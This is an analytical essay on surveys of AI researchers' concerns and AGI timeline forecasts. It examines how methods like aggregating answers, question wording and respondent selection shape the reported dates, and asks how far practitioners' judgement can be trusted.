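In summer 2024, researchers at University College London (UCL) invited nearly 100,000 people who had written AI papers to take a survey, and analysed 4,260 replies. Their paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), includes 3,718 written answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the answers by hand, giving each up to three labels.

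About 3% named existential risk, with answers such as "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction". Ananya Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, describes this category as advanced, out-of-control AI that threatens human existence. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%).

The other 97% include anyone who was more worried about something else. Suppose one researcher rates her worry about misuse at 9 out of 10 and her worry about losing control of AI at 8, while a colleague rates them 2 and 0. Both would name misuse, so both would count among the 97%, although only the colleague is unworried about losing control. Treating everyone who didn't name a risk as unworried about it would also mean that 89% of researchers were unworried about malicious use, the most common answer.

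People can want action on an issue without considering it their greatest worry. In the same survey, only 1.1% gave training data as their greatest worry. But when O'Donovan and colleagues asked directly whether AI companies should be free to train on any publicly available text and images, more than 65% wanted some restriction, such as requiring permission or letting creators opt out.

The 3% also depends on how the team drew its categories. Another 4.0% of answers were about alignment and control, such as AI making important decisions when nobody knows whether it shares human interests. Karanam mentions this larger group and writes that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story." Adding the categories for advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) brings the total to at most 12% of answers. The actual share could be lower because one answer could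 have several labels.

Researchers who are positive about AI can still think its risks need attention. In the survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Yet only 1.4%, or about 52 people, wrote that nothing worried them, including one who explained, "Nothing, it's just a software." *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the survey's full report from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, also reports that researchers thought it more important for society to debate the risks than the benefits.

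O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as normal technology rather than as a potential superintelligence. The answers support this as a description of what researchers prioritize, at least among the roughly 5% of invitees who completed the survey. But they don't show that researchers expect AI to remain a normal technology, since 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and only 24% disagreed.

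About 5% of those who called AGI inevitable wrote about existential risk or alignment, a small share but higher than the 1% among those who disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI and had no question about when it would arrive, so a researcher who called it inevitable could have expected it in 2030 or in 2200.

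## What surveys of AI researchers have asked and found

Unlike the UCL survey, several others have defined strong AI, or something close to it, and asked researchers for a date.

### Early polls

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, published the first such survey in 1973. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence how many years it would take to reach "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce the five points on his graph: 0% for five years, 1% for ten, 17% for twenty, 19% for fifty and 25% for more than fifty. These add up to only 62%, so they may be numbers of people, with 62 of the 67 answering. Either way, the median answer was fifty years, or about 2022. Michie gave no response rate. He also asked about the risk that machines would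 eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

Researchers were more doubtful at a 2006 conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary. In a vote on the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% of the 123 voters chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never".

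In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a questionnaire to about 550 people and got 170 answers, a response rate of 31%. They had chosen four very different groups:

- people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, many of them critical of bold claims (43 of 88 answered)
- people at two conferences on AGI (72 of 111)
- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence (26 of about 250)
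- the 100 most-cited living authors in AI (29 of 100)

"Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence: A Survey of Expert Opinion" introduced the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". HLMI is easier to achieve than strong AI, because the machine could fail at many jobs and be merely average at the rest. Respondents assumed that science would continue without major disruption and gave the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The medians were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The median 50% date was 2040 among people from the AGI conferences and 2048 to 2050 in the other groups.

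Respondents could also tick "never", and 28 did so for the 90% date. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the averages. Counting them as later than any year would probably have moved the 90% date past 2075.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The response rate fell each time, from about 21% in 2016 to 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. The 2023 invitations reached 18,459 working addresses, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

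These surveys use a stricter definition of HLMI, under which unaided machines must be able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore tasks in which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, not what people will adopt. This standard is harder to meet than strong AI because it includes physical work and requires machines to cost less than human workers.

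In 2016 the surveyed researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061, and in 2022 by 2060. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, that date was 2047. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that a shift this large was very unlikely to be due to chance. The 2023 survey also covered four more publication venues than the 2022 survey, but researchers from the new venues gave similar answers. Forecasts for narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, moved by only one year on average. For 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, researchers in 2023 gave later dates than researchers had in 2016.

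AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The 50% date for HLMI was 2042, which was 18 years away, compared with 45 years away in the survey eight years earlier. These answers predate the coding agents and mathematical proofs of 2026.

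The 2024 AI Impacts survey helps put the UCL figure of 3% in context. When asked directly about a powerful AI with badly set goals, 46% of respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. The survey's median estimate of the chance that future AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, was 10%, up from 5% in 2023.

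### The expert panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the eight-week debate between sceptics and concerned forecasters, also runs a regular panel of experts and superforecasters. In April and May 2026, it asked them about AGI, using a demanding definition under which AI must do better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates are conditional. For example, someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and half of that chance to the years up to 2050, gives it only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, so their overall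 median is later than 2050.

The same experts expected fast progress on METR's tests. The median expert gave even odds that by 2030 a model would succeed at eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. Superforecasters expected this by 2028 and the public by 2037. The typical expert therefore expects AI to do a full day's programming fairly reliably about twenty years before AGI. This fits the view that METR's tests leave out much of what people do at work.

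| When asked | What the date is for | 50% date | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Computing with adult human-level intelligence | about 2022 | History | Müller and Bostrom |
| 2012–2013 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 | History | Müller and Bostrom |
| 2016 | HLMI | 2061 | History | Grace and colleagues |
| 2016 | Full automation of labour | 2136 | History | Grace and colleagues |
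| 2022 | HLMI | 2060 | History | Grace and colleagues |
| 2022 | Full automation of labour | 2164 | History | Grace and colleagues |
| October 2023 | HLMI | 2047 | History | Grace and colleagues |
| October 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 | History | Grace and colleagues |
| December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 | Latest of its series | Portfolio |
| December 2024 | Full automation of labour | 2098 | Latest of its series | Portfolio |
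| April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | Current | Forecasting Research Institute |

### How AI Impacts turns answers into one date

No single researcher's answer is behind AI Impacts' 2047. The organisation calculates its dates in three steps:

1. Each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for example 10% within 10 years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 60.
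2. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to them, a smooth curve that starts at zero and rises towards 100%. Two numbers determine its shape, so it usually can't pass through all three points exactly and has to compromise.
3. For every year, AI Impacts averages the probabilities on all the individual curves. The published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI arriving by 2047 at 10%, 50% and 90%. Their average is 50%, so the published date is 2047. Three researchers who all say 50% would produce the same date. A group split evenly between people certain that HLMI will arrive by 2047 and people certain that it won't would also produce that date, although nobody in the group would give 2047 as a median.

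Researchers disagree widely. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median year given for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because some people chose very distant years. The standard deviation was 153 years. The margin of error around AI Impacts' average was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues attribute this to more respondents rather than closer agreement. They also found that in 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America.

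In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that fitting and combining the curves both involve judgement calls. For instance, a gamma curve always approaches 100%, so AI Impacts has to treat a researcher who thinks HLMI may never arrive as if she expected it in the very distant future.

Averaging also gives a lot of weight to people who expect a long wait. If four out of ten researchers see almost no chance of HLMI this century, the other six must average 83% before the group average reaches 50%. If AI Impacts instead used the median of the ten researchers' own 50% dates, the result would be the same whether those four said 2150 or 3000.

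*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 survey's median answers for the full automation of labour as 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, which puts the 50% date in 2116. The averaged curve for the same survey gives 2136. The choice of average probably accounts for part of the twenty-year difference, though the two calculations may not use exactly the same answers.

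### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

In the 2023 survey, 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of it by 2047. Another question asked about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast of the 774 people who answered it gave a 50% chance by 2116.

The two dates seem inconsistent. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all the tasks in any occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later. The gap was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 56 in 2024. Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, wondered whether respondents really expected AI to be better than people at everything, including AI research, and then for "several generations" to pass before it could do every job. He suspected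 they hadn't thought about it very hard.

If both questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, caused by the wording rather than by what people believe. Grace and colleagues don't know whether framing explains the whole gap, and they point to two other differences between the questions.

Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so someone who expects a great war or a ban on AI research might give a later date for full automation. But the 2023 forecast gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, so its chance by 2047 was probably around 15% to 20%, compared with 50% for HLMI. For disruption alone to explain the gap, respondents would have to think it 60% to 70% likely that something will stop AI from reaching that level by 2047.

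The other difference seems more important. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and estimated a date for it. Someone who has just thought about a hard job, such as nursery teaching, will probably give a later date than someone who reads "every task" and thinks of the tasks in her own field. If so, 2116 is the more carefully considered answer, and 2047 is too early because people forgot the hard cases. But people who concentrate on one hard job may also overestimate how long it will take to automate.

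Some respondents may also have given dates for adoption, despite instructions not to. Even specialists can read "full automation of labour" as an economic event. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted mainly by language models and checked by researchers, describes the milestone as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If many respondents made the same mistake, 2047 is a better guide to when machines will have the ability, and 2116 is closer to when companies will have finished adopting them.

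Another result from the same survey fits the earlier date better. AI Impacts asked how likely it was that AI would be vastly better than people in all professions within thirty years of HLMI, and the median answer was 60%. Such an AI could presumably do every job, so the typical respondent doesn't seem to expect a seven-decade delay.

AI Impacts also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. If an area had covered a third of the distance in ten years, the rest would be projected to take another twenty. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for full automation. This method assumes a constant pace, and each projection covers only one area, while strong AI would require even the slowest area to reach human level.

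I would put more weight on 2047 than on 2116 as an estimate of what researchers believe about AI's ability, but I wouldn't put much weight on the exact year.

Changes between surveys are more informative, because AI Impacts repeats nearly the same wording each time. From 2022 to 2024, the date for HLMI moved 18 years earlier and the date for full automation moved 66 years earlier. But a single shift can mislead, since between 2016 and 2022 the date for full automation moved 28 years later while the date for HLMI hardly changed.

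### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also words every timing question in two ways. It gives half of the respondents a probability and asks for the year ("when will the chance reach 50%?"), and gives the rest a year and asks for the probability ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). The assignment is random, so the two groups should have similar beliefs on average.

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers' forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) depended on how the question was asked. For researchers asked to name the year by which HLMI would have a given probability, the combined forecast reached 50% in 2040. For those asked how probable HLMI was by a given year, it didn't reach 50% until 2057. AI Impacts combines the two groups to get 2047. Asking for probabilities also led to later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

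One possible reason is that asking people for the year when the chance will reach 50% implies that it will get there, so they look for a date that sounds reasonable. If they are asked for a probability instead, a cautious person can write 20%. This explanation is a guess, and it doesn't show which group's answers are closer to what people would say after more thought.

The difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined date between 2022 and 2023. But the shift was real, since even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

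### The AAAI question about scaling

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society, published a report by a panel on the future of AI research. The panel had surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. Of these, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI.

People often cite this as evidence that AGI is far away, but the question was about a method and had no date in it. Suppose a researcher gives scaling alone a 20% chance of producing AGI within ten years. If it doesn't, she sees a 50% chance that someone will find the missing idea and make it work in that time. Her total is:

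20% + (80% × 50%) = 60%

She would answer "unlikely" to AAAI's question and still have a median less than ten years away.

Sutskever, Patel and LeCun all think that present models lack something basic, but none of them expects strong AI to take many decades.

Conversely, someone could disagree with the 76% and still have a timeline of fifty years or more. She might believe that scaling would work in principle but would need another billionfold increase in computing, and also accept Erdil's argument that companies can't keep up that growth.

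What counts as a "current approach" is also unclear. Reasoning models were new when the report came out, and a respondent who took the phrase to mean ever larger models trained to predict text could regard large-scale reinforcement learning as something different. If AGI then came from a reasoning model with a better memory, that respondent could fairly claim to have been right.

The result does count against short timelines that depend only on more computing power and data. Three quarters of the respondents doubted that these would be enough, so they must either expect a new idea or doubt that AGI will arrive at all. The survey doesn't show how many held each view, or how soon those expecting a new idea thought it would come.

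A small poll from October 2026 asked researchers both how AGI might be reached and when. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. About 52% thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Yet 66% thought that it already exists (22%) or expected it within two years (24%) or in three to five years (19%). At least 18% of the sample, or about 19 people, must therefore belong to both groups. Some of them may think that AGI already exists, in which case it is unclear what breakthrough they had in mind.

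More than a decade earlier, Müller and Bostrom had asked which research approaches would contribute most to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and let respondents choose as many as they liked. Cognitive science was the most common choice at 48%, while 40% chose artificial neural networks and 33% chose methods that were still unknown. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches respondents chose and the dates they gave for HLMI.

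## How much practitioners' judgement tells us about timing

Someone who knows little about AI may reasonably decide to believe the people who build it. If an engineer with ten years in the field says that he sees no sign of strong AI, she has few ways to check. The argument for taking his word has four premises:

1. Practitioners know the systems better than other people do.
2. That knowledge also makes them better at forecasting the field.
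3. They say in public what they believe.
4. The practitioners we hear from think much as the rest do.

The same premises support believing Tao Lin of Anthropic, who expects broadly superhuman AI by roughly the end of 2027. Deferring to practitioners therefore can't settle a disagreement between them, and each premise has to hold for people with short timelines as well as those with long ones.

### What people know about their own tools

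People who work with a model every day usually learn where it fails, often long before outsiders do. But they are badly placed to judge how much difference it makes to their work, because they would have to compare their day with how it would have gone without AI.

METR tested how well developers judge AI's effect on their own speed in the first half of 2025, in a trial that Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* (2025) describes in detail. Sixteen experienced developers picked 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, each an hour or two long, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Afterwards the developers estimated that AI had sped them up by 20%, but it had made the tasks take 19% longer. They misjudged the effect even though they had just done the work, knew the code well and had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

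The slowdown did not reappear in METR's second trial, which began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, so either result could be due to chance.

The true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR they had held back some tasks from the study. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty.

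When developers hold back the tasks that AI helps with most, a trial can miss much of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI cuts three of them to one hour each and the other seven to nine hours each. AI would save her 34 hours out of 100. If she holds back the three tasks that AI does best, METR would measure a saving of only 7 hours out of 70, or 10%. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models probably do speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

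The gap of about 40 percentage points between what participants in the first trial believed and what was measured still matters. METR knew of no other study that had compared the two for the same people, so nobody can say whether the gap has shrunk. But the trial tested how well programmers judge a coding assistant, and researchers may be better at judging the obstacles in their own field.

Between February and April, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent thought that AI made them three times as fast at tasks but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. The two can differ because a researcher may use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a day, even though she never needed it. Respondents recalled that AI made their work about 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR was measuring a slowdown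 in other developers.

METR's own employees, who know about the trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both were overstating their gains.

### The polls at Anthropic

Anthropic's employees build the models and use versions that nobody else has, so their opinions ought to count for more. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of them when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because few people had answered, METR had doubts about how the company had worded and graded the questions, and its own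 research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

In another staff poll, which wunan discusses sceptically in *wunan's Shortform*, heavy users of an earlier model reported a median twofold gain. The Indian Express reports that the 12-fold average of October 2026 was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae (2026), METR discounted the 12-fold figure partly because employees had put little effort into their answers, which they gave in polls on Slack, the company's chat system.

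METR distrusted both the survey of 16 people, which made Opus 4.6 look safe, and the Slack polls, which made the newest model look extraordinary. A sceptic who dismisses the 12-fold figure should be equally wary when staff say that a model can't do their jobs.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises Anthropic for seeming to claim a fourfold gain while publishing almost nothing about how it had surveyed them. But it counts surveys of employees and managers among the best ways to measure the effect of models that the public can't use. METR recommends asking managers, who may be less biased about their staff's work than the staff are.

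Company records can be used instead of practitioners' impressions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026) inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. He had to assume that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

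### From knowing a system to dating the field

The second premise is much weaker than the first. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) drew on a database of 257 published AI predictions going back to the 1950s. Ninety-five of these gave a date for AI that can match people, and they reduced each to a single median year. The dates varied widely, and the most common prediction was that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They also tested the old joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, and found no evidence for it. Brooks took this analysis to mean that everyone just guesses.

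Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data never recorded who was an expert. A column labelled "expert authority" recorded how each prediction had been reached, and they seem to have read it as a list of experts. Brooks, for example, was counted as both an expert and a non-expert because he had relied on his own authority in one prediction and not in another. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was a mistake. The correction invalidates this evidence against experts but doesn't show that they forecast well.

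There are other reasons to doubt practitioners' judgement about timing. People develop good judgement when they make many similar predictions and soon find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters get this practice every day, but nobody has ever seen a prediction of strong AI come true. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field lacks resolved forecasts to check people against, and that researchers with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

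AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) draws a milder conclusion from the disagreement. If predictions differ by a century, many of them must be badly wrong, but the whole spread may still be informative. AI Impacts also treats the similarity of old and new predictions as weak evidence that forecasters pay little attention to developments in the field. That criticism is now somewhat weaker, because forecasters who always said "twenty years" would give the same wait in every survey, whereas the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence in AI Impacts' own surveys more than halved between 2016 and 2024.

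Forecasters can also rely on an explicit model instead of an expert's feeling. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, concluded from case studies that models do better than expert judgement and that experts are generally overconfident. Other people can also check a model's assumptions. But models can be badly wrong too, as the AI Futures Project's was about the acceleration that METR reported in November.

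### When experts see no path

Many practitioners with long timelines say, as Ng did, that they see no realistic path from present systems to strong AI, but don't forecast when it will arrive. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that this is weak evidence about timing, because important inventions often seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the people who go on to make them.

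In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and in 1942 he ran one. People also often cite Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus and, in a speech in September 1933, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech and, by his own account, thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards.

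People with long timelines can also point to practitioners who expected strong AI too soon, despite knowing the systems of their time as well as anyone. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who had helped write one of the first AI programs, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, expected researchers to largely solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation.

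These stories show that great experts can be wrong in either direction. They can't show which mistake is more common, because people remember and repeat the surprising cases and rarely mention, for example, an engineer who saw no path to some machine in 1901 and was right.

An example with invented numbers shows what is missing. Suppose a full record covers 100 technologies, and for each one, someone asked the leading practitioners whether they could see a path to it. Ten of the technologies arrived within ten years of the question.

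| What practitioners said | Arrived within ten years | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| "We see no path" | 4 | 72 |
| "We see a path" | 6 | 18 |

Practitioners in this example are well worth listening to, although their opinion should not decide a forecast by itself. Before anyone asks them, a technology has a 10% chance of arriving within ten years. If they see no path, the chance falls to 4 in 76, or about 5%, and if they see one, it rises to 6 in 24, or 25%. An essayist could still make them look foolish by writing up only the four surprises in the first row or only the 18 disappointments in the second.

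A real version of the table would need a rule for choosing technologies before looking at how they turned out. A historian could list every future machine that engineering journals discussed in certain years, record what the people working on each one expected, and only then look up what happened, including for machines that were never built. She would also have to separate practitioners from eminent people in neighbouring fields. Yudkowsky and his opponents don't take their examples from a list like this, so nobody knows the real numbers.

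Naming a specific obstacle is more useful than reporting a feeling that there is no path, because other people can check whether the obstacle is still there. Brooks's point about cats and salamanders and Ng's about machine translation gave readers specific weaknesses to track, and anyone who did so would have shortened their timeline when those weaknesses faded.

### What practitioners stand to gain

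The third premise is that practitioners say what they believe. Many have something to gain from predicting that strong AI will come soon. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR published its findings the same month that Anthropic planned to go public, in what could be the largest share offering ever. A company that seems close to strong AI is easier to sell, and its employees often own shares. It is also easier to raise money for AI safety work when the danger seems near.

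But practitioners can have a financial interest in reassuring views too. When Ng played down the danger, he worked for a company that would have gained nothing from public alarm. LeCun is building the kind of system that he says language models can't replace. Late dates are also safer for a researcher's reputation in some ways. A researcher who wrongly predicts strong AI by 2028 will soon be embarrassed, but one who predicts it by 2060 will probably have retired before anyone can check.

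Even a single company can have incentives both to overstate and to understate its progress. Anthropic's rules tie safety measures to how fast AI is speeding up the company's research, so a high figure may impress investors but also bring the company closer to its own limits. KSL reports METR's view that the company's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anyone who assumed the company always exaggerates would have corrected that report in the wrong direction. METR isn't wholly detached either. It takes no payment from AI companies, but it depends on them for access and uses free computing credits they provide.

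Incentives are therefore a poor guide to which way a statement is wrong. A statement is more convincing when it goes against the speaker's interests, as when Oriol Vinyals said that models like the ones he helps build can't learn from experience. Anonymous surveys also help, because nobody can quote respondents' answers against them. Neither helps with honest mistakes, which are presumably what the developers in METR's trial made.

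### Who enters the field and who gets heard

A person who thinks that AGI is impossible seldom makes a career of building it. After finding the spreadsheet error, Grace published a comparison that Armstrong had made from the same data, this time grouping people by what they did:

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
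| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose the nearer period. Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse", but the direction is unsurprising. The difference could mean that optimists choose to work on AGI, or that working on it teaches people something others don't know. The table can't distinguish between these explanations. That would require asking students for their predicted dates before they chose a field and again years later.

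AI Impacts guessed in 2015 that choosing a group inclined to optimism could make the median predicted date around two decades earlier. It thought that using public statements instead of surveys made the date earlier by less than another decade, because people are more likely to make and publish predictions that something will happen soon. But in Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median date from people at AGI conferences was only 8 to 10 years earlier than the other groups' medians. Two decades therefore looks like a high estimate, and adding twenty years to every early forecast would be a mistake.

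Selection can also skew surveys towards late dates. The respondents to the AAAI survey mostly doubted that scaling would lead to AGI, but they were largely academics, and an academic who becomes convinced that a large company will build strong AI soon has a good reason to work there. Such moves make the remaining academics a little more sceptical on average and the company's researchers a little less so, even if nobody else changes their mind. Asking only one of these groups therefore gives a misleading picture of the field.

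Surveys reach more people, but most of those invited don't answer. About 2% of the people METR e-mailed for its survey of AI use answered, compared with about 10% in AI Impacts' latest survey of researchers. Suppose 10% answer, and 60% of them expect strong AI by 2050. The true share among everyone invited could then be anywhere from 6%, if none of the others agree, to 96%, if all of them do. It is very unlikely to be near either end, but a large number of answers doesn't narrow that range if the people who answer differ from those who don't.

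### Recent track records

Some forecasts from the past few years can now be checked, though they concern particular abilities and not strong AI. Williams recounts that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025. AI specialists in the same tournament gave it a higher chance, but they also thought it unlikely.

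One such miss proves little, because a calibrated forecaster who gives 2.3% to many events should see about one in 43 of them happen. Repeated misses in the same direction matter more. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its current panel was also substantially underestimating progress.

People with short timelines have underestimated progress too. METR's estimate for Anthropic was well above the speed-up that Ryan Greenblatt had forecast for 2026, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either, according to Zvi. But Greenblatt may have been closer than he seems if his forecast was about AI's contribution alone. One account attributes only 44% of the acceleration to AI, which would mean AI raised the pace by a factor of 2^0.44, or about 1.36. That is just above 1.3, the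 top of Greenblatt's range.

The best-known successful forecast is Daniel Kokotajlo's. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a scenario of how AI would develop up to 2026, and Williams judges that it has held up surprisingly well. This is good evidence of skill, but it would be stronger if people had singled him out in advance, because many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021 and readers now remember the one who did well.

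Short-timeline forecasts have failed as well. Armstrong and Sotala cite a 2011 prediction that AIs would be replacing scientists and other thinking professions within a decade, which didn't happen. More recently, *AI 2027* published a chart in which AI would by now complete software tasks that take a person months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take more than a year. Naam contrasts this with the 16 minutes he calculates for dependable work at OpenAI. His comparison has weaknesses, and the chart showed a fast scenario rather than the median forecast, but these don't come close to explaining the gap between minutes and months.

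Zvi, however, reads METR's study as putting Anthropic's research speed-up several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. So the scenario looks much too fast when judged by the length of real tasks and slightly too slow when judged by the pace of research. This fits a wider pattern in recent forecasts, in which sceptics have mostly underestimated test scores, while people with short timelines have overestimated what AI would do in ordinary work.

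A good record of predicting test scores is limited evidence about when strong AI will arrive, because strong AI also depends on abilities other than those the tests measure. A forecaster who was right about the Olympiad probably understood how quickly training improves skills that a program can check. Predicting that result gave her no practice at estimating how long the other missing abilities will take. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel could be too cautious about day-long programming tasks and still be right to put AGI around 2050.

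Her record should still count for something. Some people expected strong AI to come late because they thought deep learning would soon stall, and they were wrong about that testable part of their argument. Others expected fast progress on tests and slow progress elsewhere, and the results so far give them little reason to change their forecasts. Forecasts about ordinary work would tell us more. If Kokotajlo and Narayanan each wrote down how often agents would finish an ordinary week's work without help in 2027, 2028 and 2029, readers could compare their judgement on something much closer to strong AI than test scores, before strong AI arrived.
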